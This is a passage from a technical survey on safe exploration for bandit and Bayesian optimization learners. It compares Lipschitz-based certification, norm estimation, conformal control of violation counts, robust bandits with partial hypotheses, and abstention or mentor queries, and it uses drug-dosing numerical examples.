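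### Why a single deviating action defeats efficient learners

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that, even for reward, no algorithm can both check for errors everywhere and learn quickly on linear problems. An algorithm with regret of order d√T on every linear problem has regret proportional to T on some problem where only one action deviates from linearity.

The proof starts from a linear problem with one good action and about √T inferior ones, each worse by almost 1. An efficient algorithm can play inferior actions only on the order of d√T times in total. For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 1,000 inferior actions, which the algorithm plays 5,000 times in total on average. Then it plays at least one of them no more than five times on average. By Markov's inequality, it plays that action at most 15 times with probability at least 2/3. It also plays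 inferior actions at most 15,000 times in total with probability at least 2/3, so both bounds hold together with probability at least 1/3.

Now raise the reward of that neglected action until it is the best of all, and leave everything else unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues use a *change of measure* to compare the two problems. The probability of any particular history in the new problem equals its probability in the old one, multiplied by a factor for each play of the changed action:

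P_new(history) = P_old(history) × Π P_new(rᵢ)/P_old(rᵢ),

where the rᵢ are the rewards observed from that action. In the runs described above there are at most 15 such factors, and this limit does not grow with T. The learner therefore still neglects the action with a probability that stays above some positive constant. In those runs it spends almost all its time on what is now an inferior action, so its expected regret is proportional to T.

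The argument for safety is shorter because there are no factors before the learner first plays an action. The trade-off is the same as for the one harmful action among a million. A learner that must keep its chance of a violation below δ can hardly ever try an action not already known to be safe, even if all costs are in fact linear.

### Harms that safe data cannot reveal

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove a related limit for learners that must be safe in every round. Their learner is given a class of functions that contains the true cost function. It keeps every function consistent with its data and plays only actions that all of these functions classify as safe.

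The impossibility result applies when a learner cannot expand its set of safe actions. Suppose the learner knows the exact cost of every action in the set, but for each action outside it, some function in the class matches all those costs and puts that action above the threshold. A learner that must be safe can then never leave the set. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by a constant amount, the learner loses at least that amount in every round.

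This can happen even when the class is easy to learn from unrestricted data. In one example, the cost is a linear function with no intercept, and the only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Every such function is zero there, so playing that action tells the learner nothing about the cost, and it can never establish that any other action is safe.

Sridharan and Yoo also give a more general condition. For each round, they take the loss from replacing the preferred action with a certified one and subtract a multiple of how much the remaining functions disagree about the certified action. This disagreement measures how much the learner can still learn from that action. If the average difference stays positive as T grows, no matter how the learner chooses the replacement, no safe algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than T.

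The result assumes that the true cost function is in the class, but it can be extended to a misspecified model by enlarging the class. Suppose the enlarged class contains all functions within ε = 0.02 of a straight line, and the learner knows the costs at doses 0 and 0.2 exactly. The cost at the full dose can then be anything from 0.20 to 0.60. Since the threshold is 0.5, the learner can never try the full dose, even if its true cost is 0.20. If ε has no limit, the enlarged class contains functions that match every known cost and exceed the threshold at any other action the learner chooses, so the learner cannot expand any starting set.

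Sridharan and Yoo also describe a case in which the learner can identify the true function without risk. The number of actions must be finite, and any two functions in the class must differ by at least Δ₀ on some action known from the start to be safe. The regret bound then grows in proportion to 1/Δ₀. With two candidate functions that differ by 0.2 on a safe action, the 920 trials from the earlier calculation would involve no violations. This might apply to a drug if every dangerous response at high doses also raised a measurable marker at low doses. But the designer would have to know this from pharmacology, because they could not learn from the data whether a marker accompanies harms no one has observed. Another possibility is to ask someone who already knows which actions are harmful.

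### What not knowing ε costs

Réda and colleagues study a learner that must identify the m best actions with an error probability of at most δ. They prove that the number of trials it needs depends on the largest deviation from a linear model that it must allow for, not on the actual deviation. An algorithm that is reliable for every problem with deviations up to 0.5 therefore cannot finish sooner when the problem turns out to be exactly linear, because it still has to collect enough data to rule out the nonlinear alternatives.

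One of their simulations has ten actions with five features, and the task is to find the best three. They raise the reward of the fourth-best action by 5, which makes it the best, and leave the others linear. A standard linear algorithm with a target error rate of 5% returns the wrong answer in 96% of runs. As they raise the limit on ε that their own algorithm takes as input, the number of trials it needs increases, then levels off close to what a learner without features would need.

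When ε is small and known, a learner keeps most of the benefit of using the features. In a test on epilepsy drugs, Réda and colleagues found that ε was about 0.02, while the gap between the lowest-ranked drug that should be selected and the next drug was about 0.06. Both their algorithm and the linear algorithm needed about a tenth as many trials as an algorithm that ignored the features. But they computed ε by comparing the model's predictions with the average results for every drug, which a safe learner could do only after trying every drug.

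The result on unknown misspecification in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, described earlier, extends the argument of Réda and colleagues. The paper also covers the case where the designer knows an upper limit L on the model error. If the learner widens each confidence interval by L√d, it needs no more elimination phases than in an exactly linear problem.

A learner can also adapt to a problem without being able to prove that it has. *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (Zhu, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) studies a learner that is not told how many of its features matter. The algorithm starts to recommend the best action after a number of trials that depends mainly on the features that matter, but it keeps sampling because it cannot detect when its recommendation has become correct.

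They explain why with two noiseless problems in which each of D actions has its own feature. The rewards are 1, 0, …, 0 in the first problem and 1, 0, …, 0, 2 in the second. A learner that leaves out the last feature sees the same data in both and recommends the first action, which is right only in the first problem. Certifying the answer requires checking the last feature. If these numbers were costs and the safety threshold were 1.5, a learner that assumed the last feature was irrelevant would classify the last action as safe in both problems.

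### Why good regret does not imply safety

According to Réda and colleagues, these limits are consistent with the algorithms that achieve good regret without knowing ε, because those algorithms adapt only in a weak sense. Their regret still contains a term of order ε√d T, so they keep losing reward to model error in every round. The theorem limits this loss without requiring the learner to detect the error.

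The phased algorithm of Bogunovic and Krause computes its confidence bounds as if ε were zero. Bogunovic and Krause call these bounds "hallucinated" because the bounds may be invalid when the model is wrong. As in the linear version by Lattimore and colleagues, the algorithm may discard the best action but always keeps a nearly optimal one, so the mistake reduces reward by only a limited amount per round.

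A certification rule has no comparable protection. If the learner computes its cost bounds as if ε were zero, it may certify an unsafe action, which can cause harm even if a nearly equivalent safe action exists. In the three-dose example, the learner has to widen its bound before the first patient receives the full dose, when it has not yet observed the error.

Early mistakes also matter less to average regret the longer a learner runs. Suppose it relies on a wrong model for 1,000 rounds and loses 0.5 of reward in each. Averaged over a million rounds, that loss is 0.0005 per round, and it keeps falling with more rounds. But if the learner exceeds a safety threshold in those 1,000 rounds, running longer does not reduce the count of 1,000 violations.

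Detection is more useful when the constraint limits total violation. Sridharan and Yoo show that a learner in their setting can then play any action that some remaining function classifies as safe. Each surprising violation rules out some of these functions, so for linear costs the total violation is of order d√T up to logarithms. Under misspecification, tests on individual actions could limit the total in a similar way. In the earlier example, a learner that abandons an action after 920 trials incurs a total excess of about 92 from that action, however long it runs. With 1,000 such actions the total could reach 92,000. That may be acceptable when the harm is too many notifications from an app, but it is not acceptable in a drug trial.

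A learner that must be safe in every round can still benefit from testing its model on safe actions. If the model fails the test, the learner's confidence bounds are unreliable, and it can return to its fallback action before trying anything new. Passing the test gives no further assurance about untried actions, so the learner still needs a limit on ε from another source.

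## Safety guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions

Few designers have a reliable bound on ε, so researchers have looked for safety rules that depend on something easier to know, such as how fast the cost can change between neighbouring actions, a norm estimated from observations, or the number of violations so far.

### Limiting how fast the cost can change

Fiedler and colleagues designed LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) to be safe even if the kernel and the norm limit B are wrong. It assumes two bounds. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how steeply the cost can change, so |c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for any two actions x and x′. The noise limit E is the largest error a single cost measurement can have.

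After observing a cost y at action x, the learner certifies every action x′ for which

**y + E + L·|x − x′| ≤ τ.**

The proof takes one line. The true cost at x is at most y + E, and moving to x′ can add at most L·|x − x′|, so

c(x′) ≤ c(x) + L·|x − x′| ≤ y + E + L·|x − x′| ≤ τ.

If the starting actions are safe, every later action is too. The guarantee holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability.

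For example, suppose the learner observes a cost of 0.1, the safety threshold is 0.5, E = 0.05 and L = 2. The cost can rise by 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35 before it reaches the threshold, so the learner certifies every action within a distance of 0.35/2 = 0.175.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among certified actions. Unlike in SafeOpt, a designer can change the kernel or the multiplier β during a run without affecting safety.

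Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can relate L to what they know about a system's sensitivity, and E to what they know about its instruments. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that both numbers are usually unknown. The three-dose example shows that estimating L from safe data does not solve the problem. The costs at the two safe doses give an estimated slope of 0.28. With L = 0.28 and no noise, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.40 at the full dose and wrongly certifies it, as the linear model did. With the correct L of 0.53, the bound equals the true cost of 0.60, and the learner rejects the dose.

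### When the slope or noise limit is wrong

A slope limit also defines a model class, namely all functions that never change faster than L, so the true cost can lie outside it. But this class does not amplify errors the way a linear one does. Suppose the true cost is within ε of some function that respects the limit. The argument above then gives

c(x′) ≤ y + E + L·|x − x′| + 2ε,

so a certified action exceeds the threshold by at most 2ε. This is an inference from the proof, which Fiedler and colleagues do not extend to misspecification. Each certificate starts from an observed cost, so the errors do not build up from step to step. In the three-dose example, by contrast, the linear prediction was off by 10ε.

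The bound helps little if the cost jumps. For example, the toxicity of the drug from the kernel section rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between doses 0.30 and 0.31. A learner with L = 2 and E = 0.05 that observes 0.1 at dose 0.30 certifies doses up to 0.475, where the true cost is 0.9. With a valid L of 80, the learner can raise the dose by only about 0.004 at a time and needs around 70 observations to get from dose 0 to 0.30.

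An invalid noise limit can also cause violations. If the true cost is 0.3 but a faulty measurement gives 0.1, the learner certifies actions whose cost may be as high as 0.65. LoSBO never removes an action from its certified set, so later measurements do not correct the mistake.

Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a designer has to accept some chance of failure. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and 20 rounds, E = 0.33 keeps the total chance of a misleadingly low measurement below 1%. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* obtains noise limits for other distributions by sampling many values and taking the largest. This works for heavy-tailed noise, but the designer must be able to sample from the right distribution.

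Fiedler and colleagues also discuss doubling E, which keeps every measured cost below the threshold as well as every true cost. Otherwise, an action whose true cost is just below the threshold can produce a measurement above it, which may trigger a needless emergency stop. Doubling E would also protect a patient when the "noise" is real variation in the harm, as in Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model.

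### How well LoSBO explores

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same 100 functions on which SafeOpt had failed with a rule-of-thumb β or too small a B.

| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, true norm | 30.40% | 0 | 82.45% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0.018% | 0 | 90.90% |

LoSBO did better than SafeOpt because it could use β = 2, which is too small for SafeOpt to be safe. LoSBO also lost less performance than SafeOpt when the researchers set the assumed length scale four times too long.

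The absence of violations is expected, since the researchers calculated L from the true function. They gave SafeOpt the same value, so the comparison is fair, but the experiment does not show how LoSBO would perform if an engineer had to guess L.

No theorem guarantees how much LoSBO will explore. SafeOpt's original analysis proves that, under its assumptions, the learner gets close to the best action it can safely reach. That proof needs the Gaussian process to determine the safe set, so it does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore on some problems, although they found no such problem in their experiments.

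A slope limit also gives little information about distant actions, which becomes a serious restriction when actions have many dimensions. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.175 fills less than a ten-millionth of a cube with sides of length 1, so covering the cube would take at least 14 million observations, whereas a linear model has only ten weights to learn. Fiedler and colleagues' variant LoS-GP-UCB makes the search for the next action practical in higher dimensions, but each observation still certifies only a small region.

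In the earlier example with one harmful action among a million, every pair of actions is at least 1.34 apart, and L = 0.75 is a valid limit. After observing a cost of 0, the learner can certify only actions within 0.67, so it never leaves its starting actions. It avoids the harmful action but also learns nothing about the 999,999 others.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep SafeOpt's confidence bounds and try to estimate the missing constant B. Tokmak and colleagues show that the norm of the fitted Gaussian process mean approaches the true norm from below, so it is not a safe estimate of B.

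PACSBO instead generates thousands of random functions that agree with the observations up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at various actions:

ρ(x) = Σ αₛ k(xₛ, x).

The observations fix the weights of the centres at the tried actions. The learner draws the other centres and their weights at random, taking the weights from an interval [−ā, ā] that the designer chooses. These random terms determine how each function behaves where there are no data. The norm of each function is easy to compute, and the learner derives B from these norms.

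PACSBO assumes that **the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions**. If so, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true norm is at most

(average norm of q random functions) + (range of possible norms) · √( ln(2/δ)/(2q) ).

With 5,000 random functions, a range of 10 and δ = 0.1, the last term is 0.17. Generating more functions on a computer reduces this term further, but does not make the assumption any more likely to be true. In a test with a true norm of 1, the required B fell from 5.71 with 5 observations to 1.71 with 50.

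Tokmak and colleagues point out that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the observations are few and ā is too small. They prove the bound on the norm but leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety proof that instead assumes the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The learner can then sort the random norms and choose a B that exceeds most of them. In the paper's experiments, it generates 1,000 functions and may discard just under 80 of the largest norms. With 99% confidence over the random draw, the resulting B is at least the true norm with probability 90%.

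Their safety theorem multiplies this probability by the usual 1 − δ. With their settings, the learner is safe in all rounds with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The theorem allows a failure chance of up to about 11%, much more than the 1% that Fiedler and colleagues set for SafeOpt.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. However, the researchers built those functions from the same kernel and sampled actions uniformly over the whole range, including actions that a safe learner would have to avoid. They also tuned a controller for a real pendulum in 30 experiments without a violation.

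Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their assumption. The true function is fixed, and no one can sample from the process that produced it, so choosing a distribution of random functions amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. They accept that they are "essentially" in a Bayesian setting.

### Treating the whole cost function as a random draw

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop the norm and assume instead that **the unknown function is drawn from a distribution that the designer has specified and can sample from**. The designer chooses a set of basis functions and a distribution for their weights. The learner then draws random functions, adjusts each to fit the data, and uses the highest and lowest values at each action as its bounds. It certifies an action if the highest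 sampled cost is at most τ.

This method can handle jumps, as long as the designer's distribution includes them. Tokmak and colleagues demonstrate this with Haar wavelets, which are step-shaped functions. In another example with 1,000 possible actions, the standard theory requires 21,338 random functions. A refined version counts how many of the functions touch the bounds and needs 674 for its final bounds.

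Their theorem gives a separate guarantee for each round. In the experiments, the learner is safe in any given round with probability at least 90%, again with high confidence over the random draw. This allows about two violations on average over 20 rounds. Their pendulum experiment had no violations in 20 rounds, but they leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

All of these methods estimate the unseen part of the function by assuming it resembles the random functions. In the earlier example, the drug's toxicity jumps just above dose 0.30. Suppose a harmless drug has the same toxicity at lower doses but stays at 0.1 above them. A learner that has tried only the lower doses draws its random functions from the same distribution for both drugs. With a length scale of 0.2, the toxic drug's toxicity function has a norm of at least 16, so an estimate of B = 5 might be ample for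 the harmless drug and far too low for the toxic one.

The 2025 paper gives a physical reason to expect such changes near the edge of the safe region. Suppose a system multiplies its deviation from a target by a factor a at every step. At a = 0.9999 the deviation slowly dies out, shrinking to about 0.00005 of its original size after 100,000 steps. At a = 1.0001 it grows without limit, and after the same number of steps it has grown 22,000-fold. Tokmak and colleagues use this example to argue for estimating norms locally, so that wild behaviour elsewhere does not make the learner too cautious. But a learner at the boundary needs a bound that covers the next, untried action, and its data come from the stable side.

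### Controlling the number of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops the requirement that every round be safe and, in return, needs no assumption about the shape of the cost function. The designer chooses a tolerated violation rate α, and the learner commits at most αT violations over T rounds. After each round, the learner adjusts its confidence bound on cost using online conformal prediction, a general method for adjusting the width of prediction intervals according to how often past ones failed.

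The learner keeps a running score D of its violations. After round t it updates the score as follows:

**Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + η(errₜ − a),**

where errₜ is 1 if the round was a violation and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and a is a target slightly below α. The score then determines the multiplier β in the Gaussian process bound. At D = 0 or below, β is zero, and the learner trusts the predicted cost without any margin. At D = 0.5 it is 0.67, and at D = 0.9 it is 1.64. Once D reaches 1, β is infinite and the learner may play only its known safe starting actions.

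The guarantee follows from this last step. No violation can occur while D is 1 or more, so D can pass 1 only through a single violation, which leaves it below 1 + η(1 − a). Adding up the updates gives

total violations = aT + (D_T₊₁ − D₁)/η < (T − 1)a + 1 + (1 − D₁)/η.

Zhang and colleagues set a so that the right-hand side equals αT. Their argument needs a to be positive, which requires αT to exceed 1 + (1 − D₁)/η. With η = 2 and D₁ = 0, the designer has to allow more than 1.5 violations, so this method cannot guarantee zero violations.

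With α = 5% and T = 1,000, the theorem permits 50 violations. With these values, each violation raises the score by 1.90 and each safe round lowers it by 0.097. If the first round is a violation, the learner must play starting actions for the next ten rounds.

The violations may also come close together. The score has no lower limit, so it can fall to about −49 after 500 safe rounds. The learner could then commit 25 violations in a row before its bound widened at all. This is an inference from the update rule. The effect resembles the "banked" safety that Gangrade and Saligrama criticize in knapsack formulations. The theorem doesn't limit the size of a violation either, since exceeding the threshold by 0.01 counts the same as exceeding it by 10.

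The proof never uses the Gaussian process, which affects only how well the learner performs. A learner that tried arbitrary actions, counted its violations and, after the fiftieth, returned permanently to a safe action would satisfy the same theorem. The guarantee comes from counting violations and having a safe action to return to. It holds even if the cost function changes over time, provided the starting actions remain safe.

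The learner must also notice every violation. If a drug's side effects appear months later, the score falls while harm accumulates. If the learner misses half of all violations at random, a limit of 50 recorded violations allows about 100 in total.

When measurements are noisy, the learner counts a round as a violation unless the observed cost is below τ by a safety margin. For 90% reliability over 25 rounds, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, this margin is about 0.26. Zhang and colleagues calculate the margin from a known limit on how often large errors occur, or from samples of the noise.

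In a 50-round test on an artificial problem, the conformal method used a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. It stayed below the tolerated violation rate of 30% throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible performance. SafeOpt exceeded 30% for much of the run, although it had the correct norm for the original kernel. In a separate 20-round test with the correct kernel and a tolerated rate of 10%, the two methods performed almost equally well, at 84.5% and 83%. SafeOpt committed no violations in that test, while the conformal method was allowed two.

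### Safety relative to a standard treatment

A doctor may want a new treatment to be no worse than the existing one. The patient receives only one of them, so the doctor never observes whether the new one is worse. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) adapts the conformal method to this problem.

They split earlier data from the standard treatment in two. They train a predictor of patient outcomes on one part and measure its errors on the other. Adding a high quantile of those errors to the prediction gives an upper bound U, which the outcome under the standard treatment exceeds with probability at most p. If higher outcomes are better, the learner counts a violation when

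(observed outcome under the new treatment) < U − ω,

where ω is the permitted shortfall. Some real violations escape this test because U is occasionally too low, so the learner has to aim for a stricter rate:

α′ = (α − p)/(1 − p).

With α = 5% and p = 1%, the stricter rate is about 4%. If the constraint involves four estimated outcomes, each with p = 1%, the rate falls to about 1%.

The method requires the earlier patients to be comparable with the new ones, at least after the designer reweights the data. If the data come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, the designer has to give older patients in the data the right amount of extra weight. Avery and colleagues found that the bound U becomes less reliable as these weights become less accurate.

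Their theorem states that each round is safe with probability at least 1 − α. But the proof relies on Zhang and colleagues' result, which bounds only the violation rate over the whole run, so the proof does not establish a guarantee for an individual patient.

In tests on simulated chemical reactions and film ratings, the violation rate stayed below the limit, and most of the violations the learner counted were false alarms. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medicine.

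### Trading assumptions against guarantees

| Method | What must be true | What the learner then achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler and colleagues, LoSBO | Valid L and E | No violations, with certainty |
| Tokmak and colleagues, 2025 | True norm drawn like those of the random functions | No violations, with probability about 89% in their settings |
| Tokmak and colleagues, 2026 | Cost function drawn from the designer's distribution | Each round safe with probability 90% in their settings |
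| Zhang and colleagues, without noise | Learner observes every violation | At most αT violations |

Every method in the table also needs at least one known safe action. Zhang and colleagues' learner can try other actions without assuming anything about how costs are related, but only because it is allowed to commit some violations.

A designer could combine the conformal method with LoSBO by letting the learner play a new action only if both rules accept it. If L and E are valid, there are no violations. If either is invalid, the conformal rule still limits violations to αT, provided the learner can observe them without noise. None of these papers proposes this combination, but the guarantees follow from their proofs because the starting actions always satisfy both rules.

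The limit can be low. With T = 1,000, αT = 2, η = 2 and D₁ = 0, a single violation raises the score so much that the learner plays only starting actions for almost all of the remaining run. The conformal rule then works as an emergency stop in case the slope limit is wrong. It acts only after the first violation, so it suits only harms the operator can detect and recover from.

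## Partial models, abstention and asking for help

A slope limit has to hold for every action, including those the designer knows little about. Hypotheses that describe only part of the world are another way to weaken the model-class assumption. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who sets the doses of several drugs each month. Studies have shown how the chance of symptom A depends on the doses, apart from one number that differs between patients. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands well. A conventional model needs a formula for symptom B too, and a wrong formula makes the model misspecified. A partial hypothesis can specify the chance of symptom A and allow any pattern of symptom B.

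### Robust bandits

A partial hypothesis h assigns each action x a *credal set* h(x), a closed set of probability distributions over outcomes that is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls, the set might consist of every distribution in which the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays $100 on red then has a worst-case expected payoff of $30, and so does the same bet on black. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a broader theory of learning that uses such sets in place of single distributions.

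In a *robust bandit*, which Kosoy calls an imprecise bandit, the true hypothesis h* belongs to a class the learner knows. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, set out each round as follows:

1. The learner plays an action xₜ.
2. An adversary picks any distribution in h*(xₜ).
3. The learner observes an outcome yₜ from that distribution and receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ), whose formula it knows.

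The adversary stands for everything the hypothesis leaves open. Its choices can change over time and depend on what the learner has done. The guaranteed value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set:

v(x) = min over P in h*(x) of ( expected r(x, y) when y follows P ).

If V* is the highest guaranteed value of any action, regret over T rounds is

**R_T = T·V* − (expected total reward).**

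The benchmark is therefore a player who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this framework to episodic reinforcement learning. It argues that methods that allow for misspecification through a single ε usually need a model that is accurate everywhere, while realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions. A partial hypothesis can set tight limits where the designer understands the system and none elsewhere. The robust constrained methods described earlier also use a set of possible transitions, but the designer chooses that set in advance, whereas here the learner has to find out which hypothesis is right.

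### Learning among other learners

Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent in the physical world cannot have a realizable model of that world, because an exact description would be far more complex than the agent. Kosoy and Pathak write that the difficulty is especially clear when the environment contains agents as complex as the learner. If another agent runs similar code, or can predict what the learner will do, the learner's model class would have to include something at least as complex as the learner.

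The *grain-of-truth problem* illustrates this. Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. Suppose H contains every strategy that picks moves from a fixed distribution. Alice can do well against all of these by tracking Bob's past moves and adjusting her own. But her moves then no longer follow a fixed distribution, so Bob's assumption is false. Enlarging H may not help, because the strategy that does well against the larger class may again lie outside it. Nobody has yet found a general and natural class that contains the learner's own strategy, although there has been progress with *reflective oracles*, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

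This matters for harm models whenever harm depends on what others do. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a self-driving car, physics and common habits partly determine how other cars move, but the rest depends on the individual drivers. A partial hypothesis can use probabilities for the predictable part and sets for the drivers' choices.

The usual alternative is an *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a given class. In bandits, the learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and no such guarantee is possible for some infinite classes.

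### The linear case

In the linear case, a hypothesis fixes some weighted sums of the expected outcome and leaves the others open. The expected outcome y of action x only has to satisfy

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the matrices B and C and the vector d make up the hypothesis. In Kosoy's simplified example of a city's traffic lights, residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips. They divide these trips between the beach and the cinema in ways that may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The equation fixes the sum of the two kinds of trip but not the split.

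Kosoy proves that a learner can keep regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound gets worse if the solutions of the equation barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the estimated equation can then greatly change which outcomes satisfy it. Appel and Kosoy reduce the bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear. Neither paper gives an efficient algorithm.

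Kosoy and Pathak do, for the case in which the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball. Their learner keeps a matrix V that records the combinations w = (1, x, y) of actions and average outcomes it has seen. The quantity p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w is large for unfamiliar combinations. The learner plays the action with the highest score

min over y of ( r(x, y) + λp(x, y) ).

It repeats this action until the average outcome is informative enough to update V. There are only about log T updates, and a block of n rounds between updates adds regret of about λ + n/λ. The total regret is about λ log T + T/λ, or roughly √T log T when λ = √T. The authors first proved a bound of order T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved to √T using their notes.

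Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, as they do when each outcome is one of finitely many events, such as the eight possible combinations of the doctor's three symptoms. It also happens if the actions form a general polytope, or if the constraints contain products of actions, outcomes and unknown parameters. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. These are worst-case results, so a particular problem may still be easy.

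Inequality constraints cause a different difficulty, which matters because safety requirements are usually inequalities. Kosoy reports that hypotheses of the form "the expected reward is at least b" often lead to poor regret. In one family of inequality constraints with D-dimensional actions, regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21.

### Two drugs with cost intervals

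Inequalities are manageable when there are only a few actions. Kosoy and Pathak note that a learner can then use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits that favours actions with a low estimated total loss. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs every round, the reward is 1 minus the cost, and there are two hypotheses about the range of each drug's expected cost.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Best guaranteed cost |
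|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.4, with drug A |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2, with drug B |

If hypothesis 1 is true, Exp3 keeps the expected total cost to at most 0.4T plus a term of order √T, however the costs vary within their ranges. Both hypotheses can be true at once, because Appel and Kosoy count a hypothesis as true whenever nature stays within its sets. If drug A's cost never exceeds 0.4 and drug B's never exceeds 0.2, the regret bound holds for both, and the learner's average cost approaches 0.2 or less.

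None of these papers studies a safety threshold, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and only hypothesis 1 is true. For 1,000 rounds, drug A has a loss of 0.4 per round and drug B has none. A learner that always plays drug B then has a total loss 400 below the benchmark's. If drug B's loss rises to 0.7 per round, the learner does 0.3 worse than the benchmark each round, so it can play drug B for another 1,333 rounds without any regret, violating the threshold every time. Exp3 would behave much like this, because drug B's total loss stays below drug A's for almost the whole period.

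A partial model does give a guarantee for every round if the designer knows which hypothesis is true. Under hypothesis 1, the cost of drug A never exceeds 0.4, so the drug is safe whatever the adversary does. But the learner cannot establish this from data alone. A thousand rounds in which drug A has a cost of 0.3 are consistent with both hypotheses, and under hypothesis 2 its cost could be 0.7 in the next round. In an ordinary bandit, enough observations of an action show whether it is safe, but here they do not unless the learner also knows how wide the ranges can be. For example, if no range is wider than 0.3, an average cost of 0.1 shows that the cost can never exceed 0.4.

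Kosoy and Pathak point out that their learner may never identify the true constraints if the adversary uses only some of the outcomes they allow. They consider this harmless because the learner doesn't need to know about outcomes the adversary never uses. That is correct for regret, but a safe learner has to account for outcomes the adversary has not used *yet*. Their score is optimistic about such outcomes. It gives an unfamiliar outcome a large bonus λp(x, y), so a harm that has never occurred hardly lowers an action's score.

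The guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis in the class to be true. A designer can ensure this by including one that allows every outcome, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. In the two-drug example, small errors do limited damage. If costs can fall outside their ranges by up to ε, widening every range by ε makes the hypothesis true again and raises the best guaranteed cost by at most ε.

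### Abstaining from unfamiliar inputs

A learner with no reliable model can also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. Each round, the learner observes a list of n numbers and either follows the policy (*commits*) or *abstains*. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

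Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no mentor to query. They assume that the expected reward for committing is positive at one reference input and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. An input's distance from the reference input measures how unfamiliar it is. They also assume that the inputs are independent draws from a single distribution.

Two proofs show that caution is necessary but can't always succeed. If the average distance of inputs is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. And if every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the learner can't tell whether committing would earn 1 or lose about LT, and trying it once could be ruinous.

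Their algorithm always abstains on inputs farther away than ln T. It divides the region inside that distance into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show that committing there is harmful. Up to constants, its regret is at most

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs farther away than ln T),

where σ is the noise level.

The last term accounts for the loss from abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. If the share of inputs beyond distance r falls like 1/r, about 7% of inputs in a run of a million rounds lie outside the trusted region, and abstaining on them can add about 72,000 to the loss. The first term can be even larger. With n = 1 and L + σ² = 1, it is about 1.9 million, while a learner that always abstains loses at most one million, so the bound becomes informative only in much longer runs.

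Inside the trusted region, the algorithm commits first, reversing the usual certification rule, so it will cause harm in every harmful cube it visits. The slope limit keeps each loss to about L ln T, or 14L over a million rounds, but if the reward can drop suddenly, a single commitment can lose far more. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any fixed loss becomes negligible as T grows.

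They also assume that abstaining is always harmless. A trading program can stay out of the market, and a language model can refuse a request, but a car in fast traffic cannot safely stop acting.

### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which from anything it observes beforehand. A mentor who knows the difference can show the learner which action to take, so nobody has to try the bad one.

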